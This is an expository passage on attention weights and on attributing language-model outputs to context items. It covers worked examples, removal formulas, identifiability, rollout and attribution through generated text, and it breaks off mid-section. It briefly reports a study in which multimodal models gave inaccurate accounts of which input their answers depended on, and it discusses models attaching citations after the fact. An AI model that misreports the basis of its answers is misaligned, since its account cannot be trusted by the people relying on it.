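# Attention weights and the attribution of language model outputs to items in the context

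## What an attention weight is and what it can mean to use a context item

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The input, called the context, may contain a question, instructions, retrieved documents and everything the model has generated so far. At many points in the calculation, the network computes a weighted average over the context, and the weights in these averages are called attention weights. Each weight is between 0 and 1, the weights in each average add up to 1, and anyone with access to the model's internals can print them next to the corresponding words.

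Attention weights are an obvious place to look when someone wants to know where an answer came from. A law firm that gives a model twenty documents and gets back one paragraph would like to know which documents mattered. Researchers call this problem attribution, and many papers have highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented the picture as an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews that practice and calls reading the weights as "importance" abstract and ill-defined. The problem isn't limited to attention, because "the model used this document" has at least five meanings, and a document can satisfy one but not another.

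### From tokens to weighted sums

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation, with six layers in each of its two halves; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so the result is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately, and an attention part, which moves information from one position to another.

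Several attention heads make up the attention part and run side by side. To get the output of one head at position $i$, the model multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. From the vector at position $i$ comes a query, $q_i$. From the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, come a key, $k_j$, and a value vector, $v_j$. The score of position $j$ is the dot product of the query with that key, divided by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key:

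$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave training with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

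$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Another learned matrix projects $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results from all its heads to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

The softmax denominator includes every score, so the weight of one item depends on all the others. A sentence can lose weight just because someone pasted another document into the context. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values and output matrix separately determine what information it takes. A large weight can therefore multiply a value vector that is close to zero.

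A further complication is that, above the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents its token alone. As *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) explains, the residual stream accumulates information from other tokens through the attention layers below. When a head in a late layer puts weight on the word "Tuesday", the vector there may also contain information from the rest of the sentence, or from a different document earlier in the context.

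A document has many attention weights. The encoder of the 2017 model, the half that processes the source sentence, has six layers of eight heads, so each token has 48 separate sets of weights. Anyone who reports "the attention on document 7" has chosen a way to combine them. As a baseline for their method of tracing statements to the context, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, average the weight on each token over all heads in all layers, then add up the averages over the tokens in a passage. This is a sensible convention, but it favors longer passages because they have more tokens to add up.

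### One head with five items

Suppose a model has a single head, and each context item has one weight and one value, which is a plain number instead of a vector. Someone asks what day a meeting is on. The context contains a start token (a marker that opens the text), two copies of the sentence "the meeting is on Tuesday", a room number and a note about Monday. The model answers "Tuesday" if the head's output exceeds 0.3.

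| Context item | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "The meeting is on Tuesday", copy A | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| "The meeting is on Tuesday", copy B | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Room number | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Note about Monday | 0.06 | −2 | −0.12 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.84 |

The output is 0.84, so the model answers "Tuesday". The start token gets 60 per cent of the weight but adds nothing to the output. Real models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, which get heavy weight but typically contribute little content.

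### How many items the head attends to

Counting the weights above zero gives five items here, and would give five thousand in a context of five thousand tokens, since an exponential is never exactly zero. A more useful figure is the effective number of attended items: the number of equally weighted items that would be as spread out as the actual weights. One version uses the entropy $H$ of the weights, a standard measure of spread. The other uses the sum of their squares:

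$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j, \qquad N_{\text{entropy}} = e^{H}, \qquad N_{\text{squares}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

If $n$ items share the weight equally, each has $1/n$, the entropy is $\ln n$ and the squares add up to $1/n$, so both versions give $n$. If one item has all the weight, both give 1. For uneven weights the squares version is lower, because squaring shrinks small weights more than large ones.

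For the Tuesday head, the squared weights are 0.36, 0.0144 twice, 0.01 and 0.0036. They add up to 0.4024, which gives an effective number of 2.5 items. The entropy is 1.214, which gives 3.4. The start token contributes nearly nine tenths of the sum of squares. If it is left out and the other four weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. Their effective number is 3.8 by squares and 3.9 by entropy, out of a possible 4. So the head either concentrates on two or three items or spreads its weight almost evenly over four, depending on whether the start token counts as an item. For a question about documents, the start token probably should not count, but its 60 per cent is still worth mentioning because it limits the documents' combined share of the average.

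Published figures need the same care because papers compute these quantities differently. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) treats attention weights as probabilities, since they are non-negative and sum to one, and takes their entropy. But before taking the entropy, it averages the weights over the heads in a layer and applies a second softmax to the averages. The second softmax flattens them a great deal, and would raise the Tuesday head from 3.4 effective items to 4.9 out of 5.

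Readers can just as easily confuse the entropy with its exponential. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) fits growth rates to several attention statistics over contexts of 16 to 128 tokens. The entropy grows roughly as the 0.27th power of the context length, while the participation ratio (another name for the squares version) grows almost in proportion to the length. These results are mostly consistent, since near-equal weights would produce both. Over that range, the logarithm of the length itself fits a power of about 0.27, and when an entropy grows like the logarithm, its exponential grows in proportion to the length.

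The name "participation ratio" can also mislead. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention pattern, so the result counts independent directions of variation instead of context items. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) is closer to the sense used here. It interprets entropy as an "effective support size", the number of positions a token draws on, and cautions that entropy does not measure distance. Four neighbouring tokens and four tokens scattered over a whole book give the same figure.

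### Attended to, contributed, necessary, sufficient

An effective number doesn't identify which items mattered or how. The loosest claim about a particular item is that the model *attended to* it, meaning that some head, or some average of heads, gave it a sizeable weight. By that standard, the Tuesday model used its start token most, and the room number, with a weight of 0.10, ranks just behind each sentence that states the answer.

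*Contribution to the head's output* depends on the value as well as the weight. An item's contribution is its term in the weighted sum, so each copy of the Tuesday sentence contributes 0.48, the Monday note contributes −0.12, and the start token and the room number contribute nothing. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that attention weights alone overlook the size of the vectors they multiply. They describe measuring either the length of each weighted vector or how close it lies to the head's output. Both measures improve on the weight alone, but each describes only one head. In a full model, another head may add the opposite contribution, and a later layer may cancel both.

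Whether the answer depended on an item is a different matter, and the direct way to find out is to take the item away. An item is *necessary* if the output changes without it. For a single head the calculation is easy, because the ratio of any two softmax weights depends only on their own two scores. When item $k$ goes, the remaining weights keep their proportions and grow by a factor of $1/(1-a_k)$, so the new output is

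$$o_{-k} = \frac{o - a_k v_k}{1 - a_k}$$

Without copy A, the Tuesday head's output is (0.84 − 0.48) / 0.88, or 0.41, and the answer is still "Tuesday". Removing only copy B gives the same result. Without either copy, only the Monday note contributes, so the output is −0.12 / 0.76, or −0.16, and the answer is no longer "Tuesday". The answer therefore requires at least one of the two copies. In a deep model, the experimenter can't just subtract an item's contribution and rescale the remaining weights, because the item has usually also altered the vectors at later positions. The experimenter has to run the whole model again without the item.

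An item is *sufficient* if it produces the output without the other evidence. If only the start token and copy A remain, their weights before rescaling are 0.60 and 0.12, and the output is 0.48 / 0.72, or 0.67. This is above the threshold, so each copy is sufficient, given the start token. The start token stays because every context includes it and it holds no evidence. Without it, a single copy would give an output of 4.

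| Context item | Output without it | Output with only it and the start token |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 2.10 | 0 |
| Copy A | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Copy B | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Room number | 0.93 | 0 |
| Note about Monday | 1.02 | −0.18 |

The start token, in the top row, contributes nothing to the sum, but removing it changes the output more than removing any other item, from 0.84 to 2.10, because the other weights become two and a half times as large. An analyst who ranked items by the absolute size of that change would therefore put the start token first. None of the removals in the column changes the answer, so an analyst who checked only for a changed answer would detect no effect from any item.

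That last result is awkward for rules that rest on necessity alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes such a rule for a compliance assistant, under which a regulatory determination that cites paragraph 7 of a document is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the determination. In the meeting example, removing either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an answer that rests entirely on two sentences in the context has no valid source under this rule. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has a less strict principle, that a unit of context should never count as important if it adds no new information to what is already there. Under that principle, one copy could count and the other could not. But the copies are identical and nothing in the head's calculation favours either, so the choice would depend on which one the analyst considered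 first.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) connects the use of necessity and sufficiency in explaining models with earlier work in logic, probability and the theory of causation. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. This does not hold for causes, because an effect does not bring about its own cause. The paper therefore defines both notions as probabilities over a set of possible inputs. The probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs containing a factor that lead to the outcome, and the probability of necessity is the share of inputs leading to the outcome that contain the factor.

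The Tuesday head shows what their definitions add. If each copy is independently present or absent with equal chance, and everything else stays in place, three of the four possible contexts produce "Tuesday", namely those with at least one copy. Copy A then has a probability of sufficiency of 1, since both contexts that contain it give the answer, and a probability of necessity of two thirds. The factor "at least one copy" scores 1 on both. This seems a better description than "neither was necessary", but it depends on which set of contexts the analyst chooses. Copy A would have a different probability of necessity if, say, copy B were nearly always present.

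A graded version of both notions suits models that output probabilities. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, a method for training models to cite, take a response $r$, the full context $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, and define

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

where $C \setminus E$ is the context without the cited sentences. A large drop indicates necessity, and a high hold indicates sufficiency. When they add the two, the full-context term cancels, which leaves $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$ as the reward. With the Tuesday head's output standing in for the log-probability, a citation of copy A alone has a drop of 0.43, a hold of −0.17 and a reward of 0.26. A citation of both copies has a drop of 1.00, a hold of 0.30 and a reward of 1.30. So this reward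 favours citing both, where a leave-one-out test, which removes each item separately and keeps the rest, would find neither of them necessary.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech detection, objected that a single importance score does not distinguish necessity from sufficiency, and proposed a separate score for each. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models can correctly report which kind of dependence applies, using ten models that take both images and text. They ran each model on both inputs together and on each input alone, and recorded whether only the image, only the text, either one, or neither reproduced the joint answer. (The two Tuesday copies are a case of "either".) They then compared the result with the model's own account. At least when the task was to name a film's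 genres from its poster and plot summary, the models' accounts overstated how often one input alone was sufficient. Neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38 per cent of cases, but the accounts implied this in only 14.3 per cent.

### Influence and support

An item *supports* a statement if it shows the statement to be true, whether or not the item influenced the model. Support therefore differs from attention, contribution, necessity and sufficiency, which all concern what happened in a model or what would have happened after some change. Both copies of the Tuesday sentence support the answer "Tuesday", and would still support it if the head had given them no weight. The start token and the Monday note influence the output without supporting the answer.

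The distinction between attribution by influence and attribution by support goes back to Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. One research community used "attribution" to mean generating citations for a model's statements, and another used it to mean tracing outputs to the training data that had shaped them. Worledge and colleagues named the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. A corroborative attribution compares the content of a source with the content of a statement. The source may contain the statement word for word, contain a valid paraphrase of it, or entail it, meaning that the statement follows from the source. *Citation Failure* (2025) condenses the idea into a test from earlier work on citation, which is that the sentence "according to E, s" should be true, where E is the evidence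 and s is the statement. The test doesn't refer to the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same statement if a different model produced it.

A contributive attribution, by contrast, compares the model with a counterfactual one. In the 2023 definition, the counterfactual is a model trained without the source, so only training documents can qualify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context the following year. Their sources may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words, and they compare the same model with and without those sources in its context. In their example, a model misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because the context doesn't contain the model's claim, but a search for influence leads to the misread sentence, which somebody trying to correct the error needs to see.

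Even a removal test needs a rule for what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues use the example of an answer that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", a measure based on the probability of the original wording may show a large effect, while a measure based on meaning shows none. If the answer becomes "at least 3,000 kilometers", the meaning has changed too, and the source counts as contributive by both measures. The Tuesday head has the same ambiguity, because removing one copy halves the head's output but does not change the answer.

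*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and putting them in the context before the model answers. In the paper's example, a model is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and attached the citation afterwards, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The text is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell them apart by checking the citation.

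"Faithful" is used more narrowly elsewhere, including in the rest of this discussion. An attribution is faithful in this sense if it reflects what influenced the output, according to some stated test, whether or not the source supports the output. Pointing to the misread fact is then a faithful attribution, but it cannot be a faithful citation as Wallat and colleagues define it, because the sentence does not support what the model wrote.

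The difference between supporting an answer and influencing it matters in practice. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) adopt the terms corroborative and contributive, and find that the larger models they tested attached citations to answers from memory about as readily as to answers from the documents.

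### What an audit has to specify

Suppose that two publishers each own one of the two copies of the Tuesday sentence, and that a contract pays every source "the model used". If "used" means necessary for the answer, neither publisher is paid. If it means sufficient, each has a full claim. If it means contributing to the output, they get equal shares. If payment follows attention weight, most of the money is assigned to the start token, which nobody owns, and the owner of the room number gets almost as much as either publisher. If "used" means supporting the answer, both publishers are paid, and so is the owner of any other document in the context that gives the day as Tuesday, even if that document had no effect on the answer. These payments differ even though the model, context and answer are the same, so an auditor who writes only that "the model used copy A" has not settled which payment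 is due.

The sense an auditor needs depends on the decision the finding will inform. A reader who wants to verify the answer needs to check for support, which requires no knowledge of the model. An investigator who suspects a planted malicious passage needs to check for influence, which a passage can have even if it supports nothing. A company that wants to know whether deleting a document will change the system's answers needs to check for necessity. It has to test deleting all the copies together, because testing each copy alone would wrongly suggest that it could delete them all and still get "Tuesday".

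## What the mathematics allows an attention weight to reveal

For a single attention head, algebra gives the exact effect of removing any item, but the item's attention weight is only part of the formula. The weight reveals even less about an item's effect on a whole model's answer, because the layers mix tokens together and the answer may depend on text the model wrote earlier.

### Removing one item from one head

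The Tuesday example already used the formula for a head's output without item $j$. Subtracting the old output $o$ from it gives

$$o_{-j} - o = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j} - o = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Engineers use this result to decide which tokens to remove from a model's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and becomes very large in long contexts. *PeekKV* (2026) proves the formula as part of a method for shrinking the cache. *CAOTE* (2025) had already ranked tokens by the size of the same change.

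The first factor rises slowly and then steeply, from about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01 to 1 at 0.5 and 99 at 0.99. The second is the head's output minus the item's value. In the Tuesday example the output is 0.84, so removing copy A changes it by (0.12 / 0.88) × (0.84 − 4), or −0.43, to the 0.41 found earlier. Removing the start token changes it by (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.84 − 0), or 1.26, to 2.10.

If an item's value equals the head's output, removing the item has no effect, whatever its weight. Suppose someone adds a sixth item with a value of 0.84 to the Tuesday head and gives it 90 per cent of the weight, while the other five share the rest in their old proportions. The output is 0.84 with or without the new item, but the item's contribution, its weight times its value, is 0.756, or nine tenths of the output. Multiplying an item's weight by its value is therefore not enough to predict the effect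 of removing it.

When all $n$ weights are equal, the first factor is $1/(n-1)$ for every item, and only the values can distinguish the items. *ValueDiff* (2026) covers the cases in between with an upper limit on the removal effect, which depends on how far the weights are from equal and how widely the values are spread. In a small example in CAOTE, the least important token is the fourth when judged by weight but the fifth once the values are included.

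An auditor who has the weights but not the values cannot work out the removal effects. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves this for tokens deleted from a cache. If the values of the deleted tokens all shift by the same vector, the keys and weights don't change, but the output that the head would have had with those tokens moves in proportion to the shift. The shift can be any size, so the weights put no limit on the error. Knowing the length of each value vector is not enough to work out the effects either, because a vector can change direction without changing length.

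### Many small weights, and contributions that cancel

The formula extends to a set of items removed together, as *DropKV* (2026) shows. Let $P$ be the total weight of the set, $m$ the weighted average of its values, and $r$ the weighted average of the values that remain. Then

$$o_{-J} - o = \frac{P}{1-P}\,(o - m) = P\,(r - m)$$

For the two copies of the Tuesday sentence, $P$ is 0.24 and $m$ is 4, so removing both changes the output by −1.00. Removing either copy alone changes it by −0.43, and the two single removals sum to −0.86. Even in one head, the effects of single removals do not add up to the effect of a joint removal.

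Many small weights can together outweigh the largest one. Suppose that in one head, one item has a weight of 0.20 and a value of 1, and 800 others each have a weight of 0.001 and a value of −0.5. The first item has 200 times the weight of any other, so it would be the only one to stand out on a heat map of the weights. But it contributes 0.20 and the others together contribute −0.40, so the output is −0.20, opposite in sign to the first item's value. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, removing any one of the 800 changes the output by 0.0003, while removing all of them changes it by 1.2.

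Contributions can also cancel. If 400 of the small items have a value of 0.5 and the other 400 have −0.5, the 800 together contribute nothing, and the output is the 0.20 from the first item. Removing the positive 400 lowers the output to 0, and removing the negative 400 raises it to 0.67. An analyst who looked only at the total for the 800 would wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant.

Real heads show a similar effect. *MomentKV* (2026) examined a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, using a standard rule that mostly discards the tokens with the least accumulated attention. The relative error in the output averaged more than 20 per cent, mainly because the average of the discarded tokens pointed in a very different direction from the average of the remaining tokens. The amount of weight lost mattered less.

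### Different weights, same output

The removal formula starts from known weights and values, so it doesn't show whether other weights could have produced the same output. If they could, then "the model gave this answer because it attended to that word" is a weak explanation, since the head might have attended to something else and produced the same result.

A small attention head shows that this is possible. It attends to three items with values 0, 1 and 2 and keys 0, 1 and 0. The query is a single number $q$, so the scores are 0, $q$ and 0.

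| Query | Weight on value 0 | Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −1.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |

The middle item has 80 per cent of the weight in one row and 10 per cent in another, but this head's output is always 1, so the difference cannot affect anything computed after it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved the general result in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, given the values. A head with $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. Each of the $d_v$ entries in the output puts one condition on them, and they must also add up to 1. If $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, there are more unknowns than conditions, so the weights can move in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output.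 The weights must also stay above zero, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions per head and position.

Anyone with access to the model can print the weights, but the inference from the weights to the output fails. Naim and Asher (2024) explain in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that weights causally explain a prediction only if different weights would have changed it. Because of non-identifiability, some changes in the weights, including large ones in the table above, leave the prediction the same.

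Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that the values cancel out, and called the remainder effective attention. In the small head, it is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for all three rows. These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, effective attention matches the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverges from them as texts get longer. It also removes a peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective attention is useful for finding weight that has no effect, but it depends only on the values and the output, so it cannot show which of the three rows the head used.

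Naim and Asher changed the projection so that the results always add up to 1, and offered a proof that they are never negative, but the proof fails. For example, with values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152. These results still produce the correct output, but the negative one is hard to interpret as a share of attention.

A more serious objection is that a head may be unable to produce most of the alternative weights. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that the weights come from products of queries and keys, so the table of scores for all positions has a rank (the number of independent rows) no greater than the length of a key, which was 64 in their model. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 sets of alternative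 weights for each by the 2019 method. Every set required a score table of full rank, above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This narrows the result considerably, but random sampling could easily miss the rare alternatives that a head can produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique. The small head above is one such case. Its keys have length 1 and its score table has rank 1, so it stays within the limit, and only the query changes between rows. Different weights give the same output because two keys are equal and one value lies halfway between the others. Repeated text can have the same effect. If two copies of a sentence have the same value, any division of weight between them gives the same output, and the head can divide the weight unevenly if their positions give them different keys. In the Tuesday example, weights of 0.23 and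 0.01 on the two copies would give the same output as 0.12 and 0.12. So the weights are least informative when two publishers want to know which of their copies mattered.

An investigator could also examine the outputs for many inputs instead of one. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studies networks that consist only of single-head attention layers in which every token can attend to every other. In these networks, the outputs for all possible inputs almost always determine the scores, and therefore the weights. In practice, the evidence weakens very quickly as layers are added. An investigator who measures how the output responds to tiny changes around a zero input needs derivatives of at least order 3 to detect the last layer's scores in a one-layer network, 7 with two layers, 19 with three and 55 with four.

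### What a position contains after several layers

Even a unique weight would refer to a position, and above the first layer the vector at a position also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how sensitive each vector was to each input token. By this measure, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. In 30 per cent of cases in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token.

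The vector at each position still carries information about its original token, even though most of its sensitivity is to other words. Applying a linear transformation to last-layer vectors and then finding the closest token in the same sentence correctly identified 93 per cent of the original tokens.

### Tracing weights through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace late attention back to the input, both using only the attention weights. Attention rollout has four steps:

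1. Average the weights over all heads in each layer, to get one matrix $W$ per layer.
2. Replace $W$ with $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second half stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged.
3. Multiply the matrices in order, with the last layer on the left: $R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$.
4. Read off the row for the position of interest. Its entries are the shares of the input tokens, and they add up to 1.

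Suppose a two-layer model has three positions: a source word, a later word that refers back to it, and the answer. In the first layer, the later word puts 0.8 of its weight on the source and 0.2 on itself, and the answer attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer puts 0.9 on the later word and 0.1 on itself. After step 2, the answer's weight on the later word is 0.45, and the later word's weight on the source is 0.4. The source's share of the answer is therefore 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.18, even though the answer never attends to the source directly. The later word's share is 0.27, and the answer position's own share is 0.55.

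Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. The analyst draws a node for every position in every layer, connects the nodes with these pipes, and calculates the largest flow that could run between the answer and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the source in the example gets 0.40, the later word 0.45 and the answer position 0.55. Each calculation may use the full capacity of the pipes, so these values add up to 1.40 and are not shares of a total.

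According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation time for rollout grows in proportion to the square of the number of tokens, and the time for flow in proportion to the fourth power. With ten times as many tokens, rollout takes 100 times as long and flow takes 10,000 times as long. *AtMan* (2023) left flow out of its comparisons on large language models for this reason.

Both methods assume that a weight measures the proportion of information that moves, or at least the most that could move. They weight attention and the residual connection equally in every layer, whatever their actual sizes, and they lose the differences between heads. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that rollout also omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward parts. An item whose value vector is zero can get a large share, and no item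 can count against the answer. In a small model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout still agreed with the effects of removing items much better than raw last-layer weights did (rank correlation 0.71 against 0.29).

Rollout also tends to produce similar results for every position as the number of layers grows. Each step averages the results of the previous one, so when the matrices mix positions strongly enough, the rows of their product converge to the same values. Biccari and colleagues observed this in models trained to predict age from blood measurements, and caution that convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

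Models that generate text raise a further problem, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token therefore attends only to itself, and any share that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. Suppose there are two tokens, and the second always divides its attention equally between them. After step 2, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own share per layer, so after 12 layers it has 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent, left. Rollout assigns the other 97 per cent to the first token, whatever the tokens mean. Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on models without this restriction. They warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that have it, unless the analyst first corrects for how many positions each token can attend to.

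### Influence through text the model has written

A model that reasons in writing, or calls software tools and summarises the results, adds its own text to the context. If it writes "the documents say Tuesday" and then answers from that note, the answer may put almost no weight on the documents. Rollout within one calculation step misses the link between the note and the documents, because each generated word enters the network as a new input token and its link to the documents lies in the earlier step that produced it.

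Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call this failure provenance collapse. In one of their airline conversations, an assistant promises a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on an earlier decision about eligibility, based on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance record. An ordinary attribution method gives its highest score to the message just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention eligibility. Tokengeist repeats the attribution for each earlier assistant message it finds until it reaches the users' messages. This raised the proportion of true sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent. Some of those conversations came from a different model than the one that supplied the attention weights. For them, the result shows that the method finds where the information came from, but it doesn't measure what influenced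 the model that wrote them.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give a general calculation, CAGE. The analyst first chooses any existing attribution method and uses it to score the influence of all earlier text, both prompt and generated, on each generated token or sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total. The result is a matrix $A$ of direct influence, in which every generated item's incoming influences add up to 1. Total influence is then the sum over paths of every length:

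$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text. If an answer depends directly on document A with weight 0.1 and on the model's note with weight 0.9, and the note depends on document A with weight 0.7 and on document B with weight 0.3, then document A gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 and document B gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A method that counts only direct influence gives document A 0.1 and document B 0.

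Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. This measure assumes that the model relied on all relevant sentences about equally, which nobody checked.

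Their second test removed prompt sentences in order of attributed importance and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11 to 16 per cent, although some margins were as small as 0.185 against 0.184. Part of the advantage comes from the normalisation. When each sentence was scored by deleting it, allowing negative influences or rows that did not add up to 1 made the results worse, and some totals grew uncontrollably. With a method based on attention and gradients, dropping only the requirement that rows add up to 1 very slightly improved both measures in an eight-billion-parameter model and left the scores equal in a larger one.

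The restrictions have drawbacks. Because every row adds up to 1, CAGE attributes the entire answer to the prompt, even if the model answered from what it learned in training and would have written the same thing without any of the documents. CAGE also discards evidence against the answer at the first step, as it would the note about Monday in the Tuesday example.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative scores. It runs the model once on the full context and once with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so that their scores add up to that difference. Within an attention head, both weights and values may change between the two runs. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.6. DeltaTrace assigns 0.8 to the change in value (the average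 weight, 0.4, times 2) and 0.8 to the change in weight (0.4 times the average value, 2). It found more of the planted evidence in long texts than the six methods it was compared with, which did not include CAGE.

DeltaTrace holds the generated text fixed while it masks the context, which can hide an influence. If an analyst deletes both copies of the Tuesday sentence but leaves the model's note in place, the note still supplies the answer, and the documents seem to have had little effect. If the model writes the note again without the documents, the answer may change. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the remaining text fixed, but measures the effect of each removal on every later step as well as on the answer. Deleting the documents lowers the probability of the note, and deleting the note lowers the probability of the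 answer, so both links are visible. This method needs about one run of the model per sentence and no access to the model's weights. Generating the text again after each removal would measure the whole effect, but would take much more compute.

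## Mathematical results on how attention spreads in longer contexts

Under softmax, each item added to a context reduces the weight on the items already there. In a context of a million tokens, a head might put most of its weight on one relevant sentence, or it might spread the weight so thinly that no item stands out. The outcome depends on how the scores compare, and several theorems published since 2025 give conditions for each case.

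### Why softmax attention must disperse

The central result, from *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), concerns "sharp" functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs no matter how many there are. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp because the answer equals one entry, while taking the average is not. To compute a sharp function, an attention head has to keep substantial weight on a few items as the list grows.

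Suppose that every score lies between two constants, $m$ and $M$, and call the difference between them $\delta$. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^M$. The denominator has $n$ terms of at least $e^m$ each. Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit, and the same argument in reverse gives a lower one:

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Since $\delta$ is constant, every weight has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. This flattening is called dispersion.

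The harder part is to show that a transformer's scores really do stay between two constants. The proof goes through the layers:

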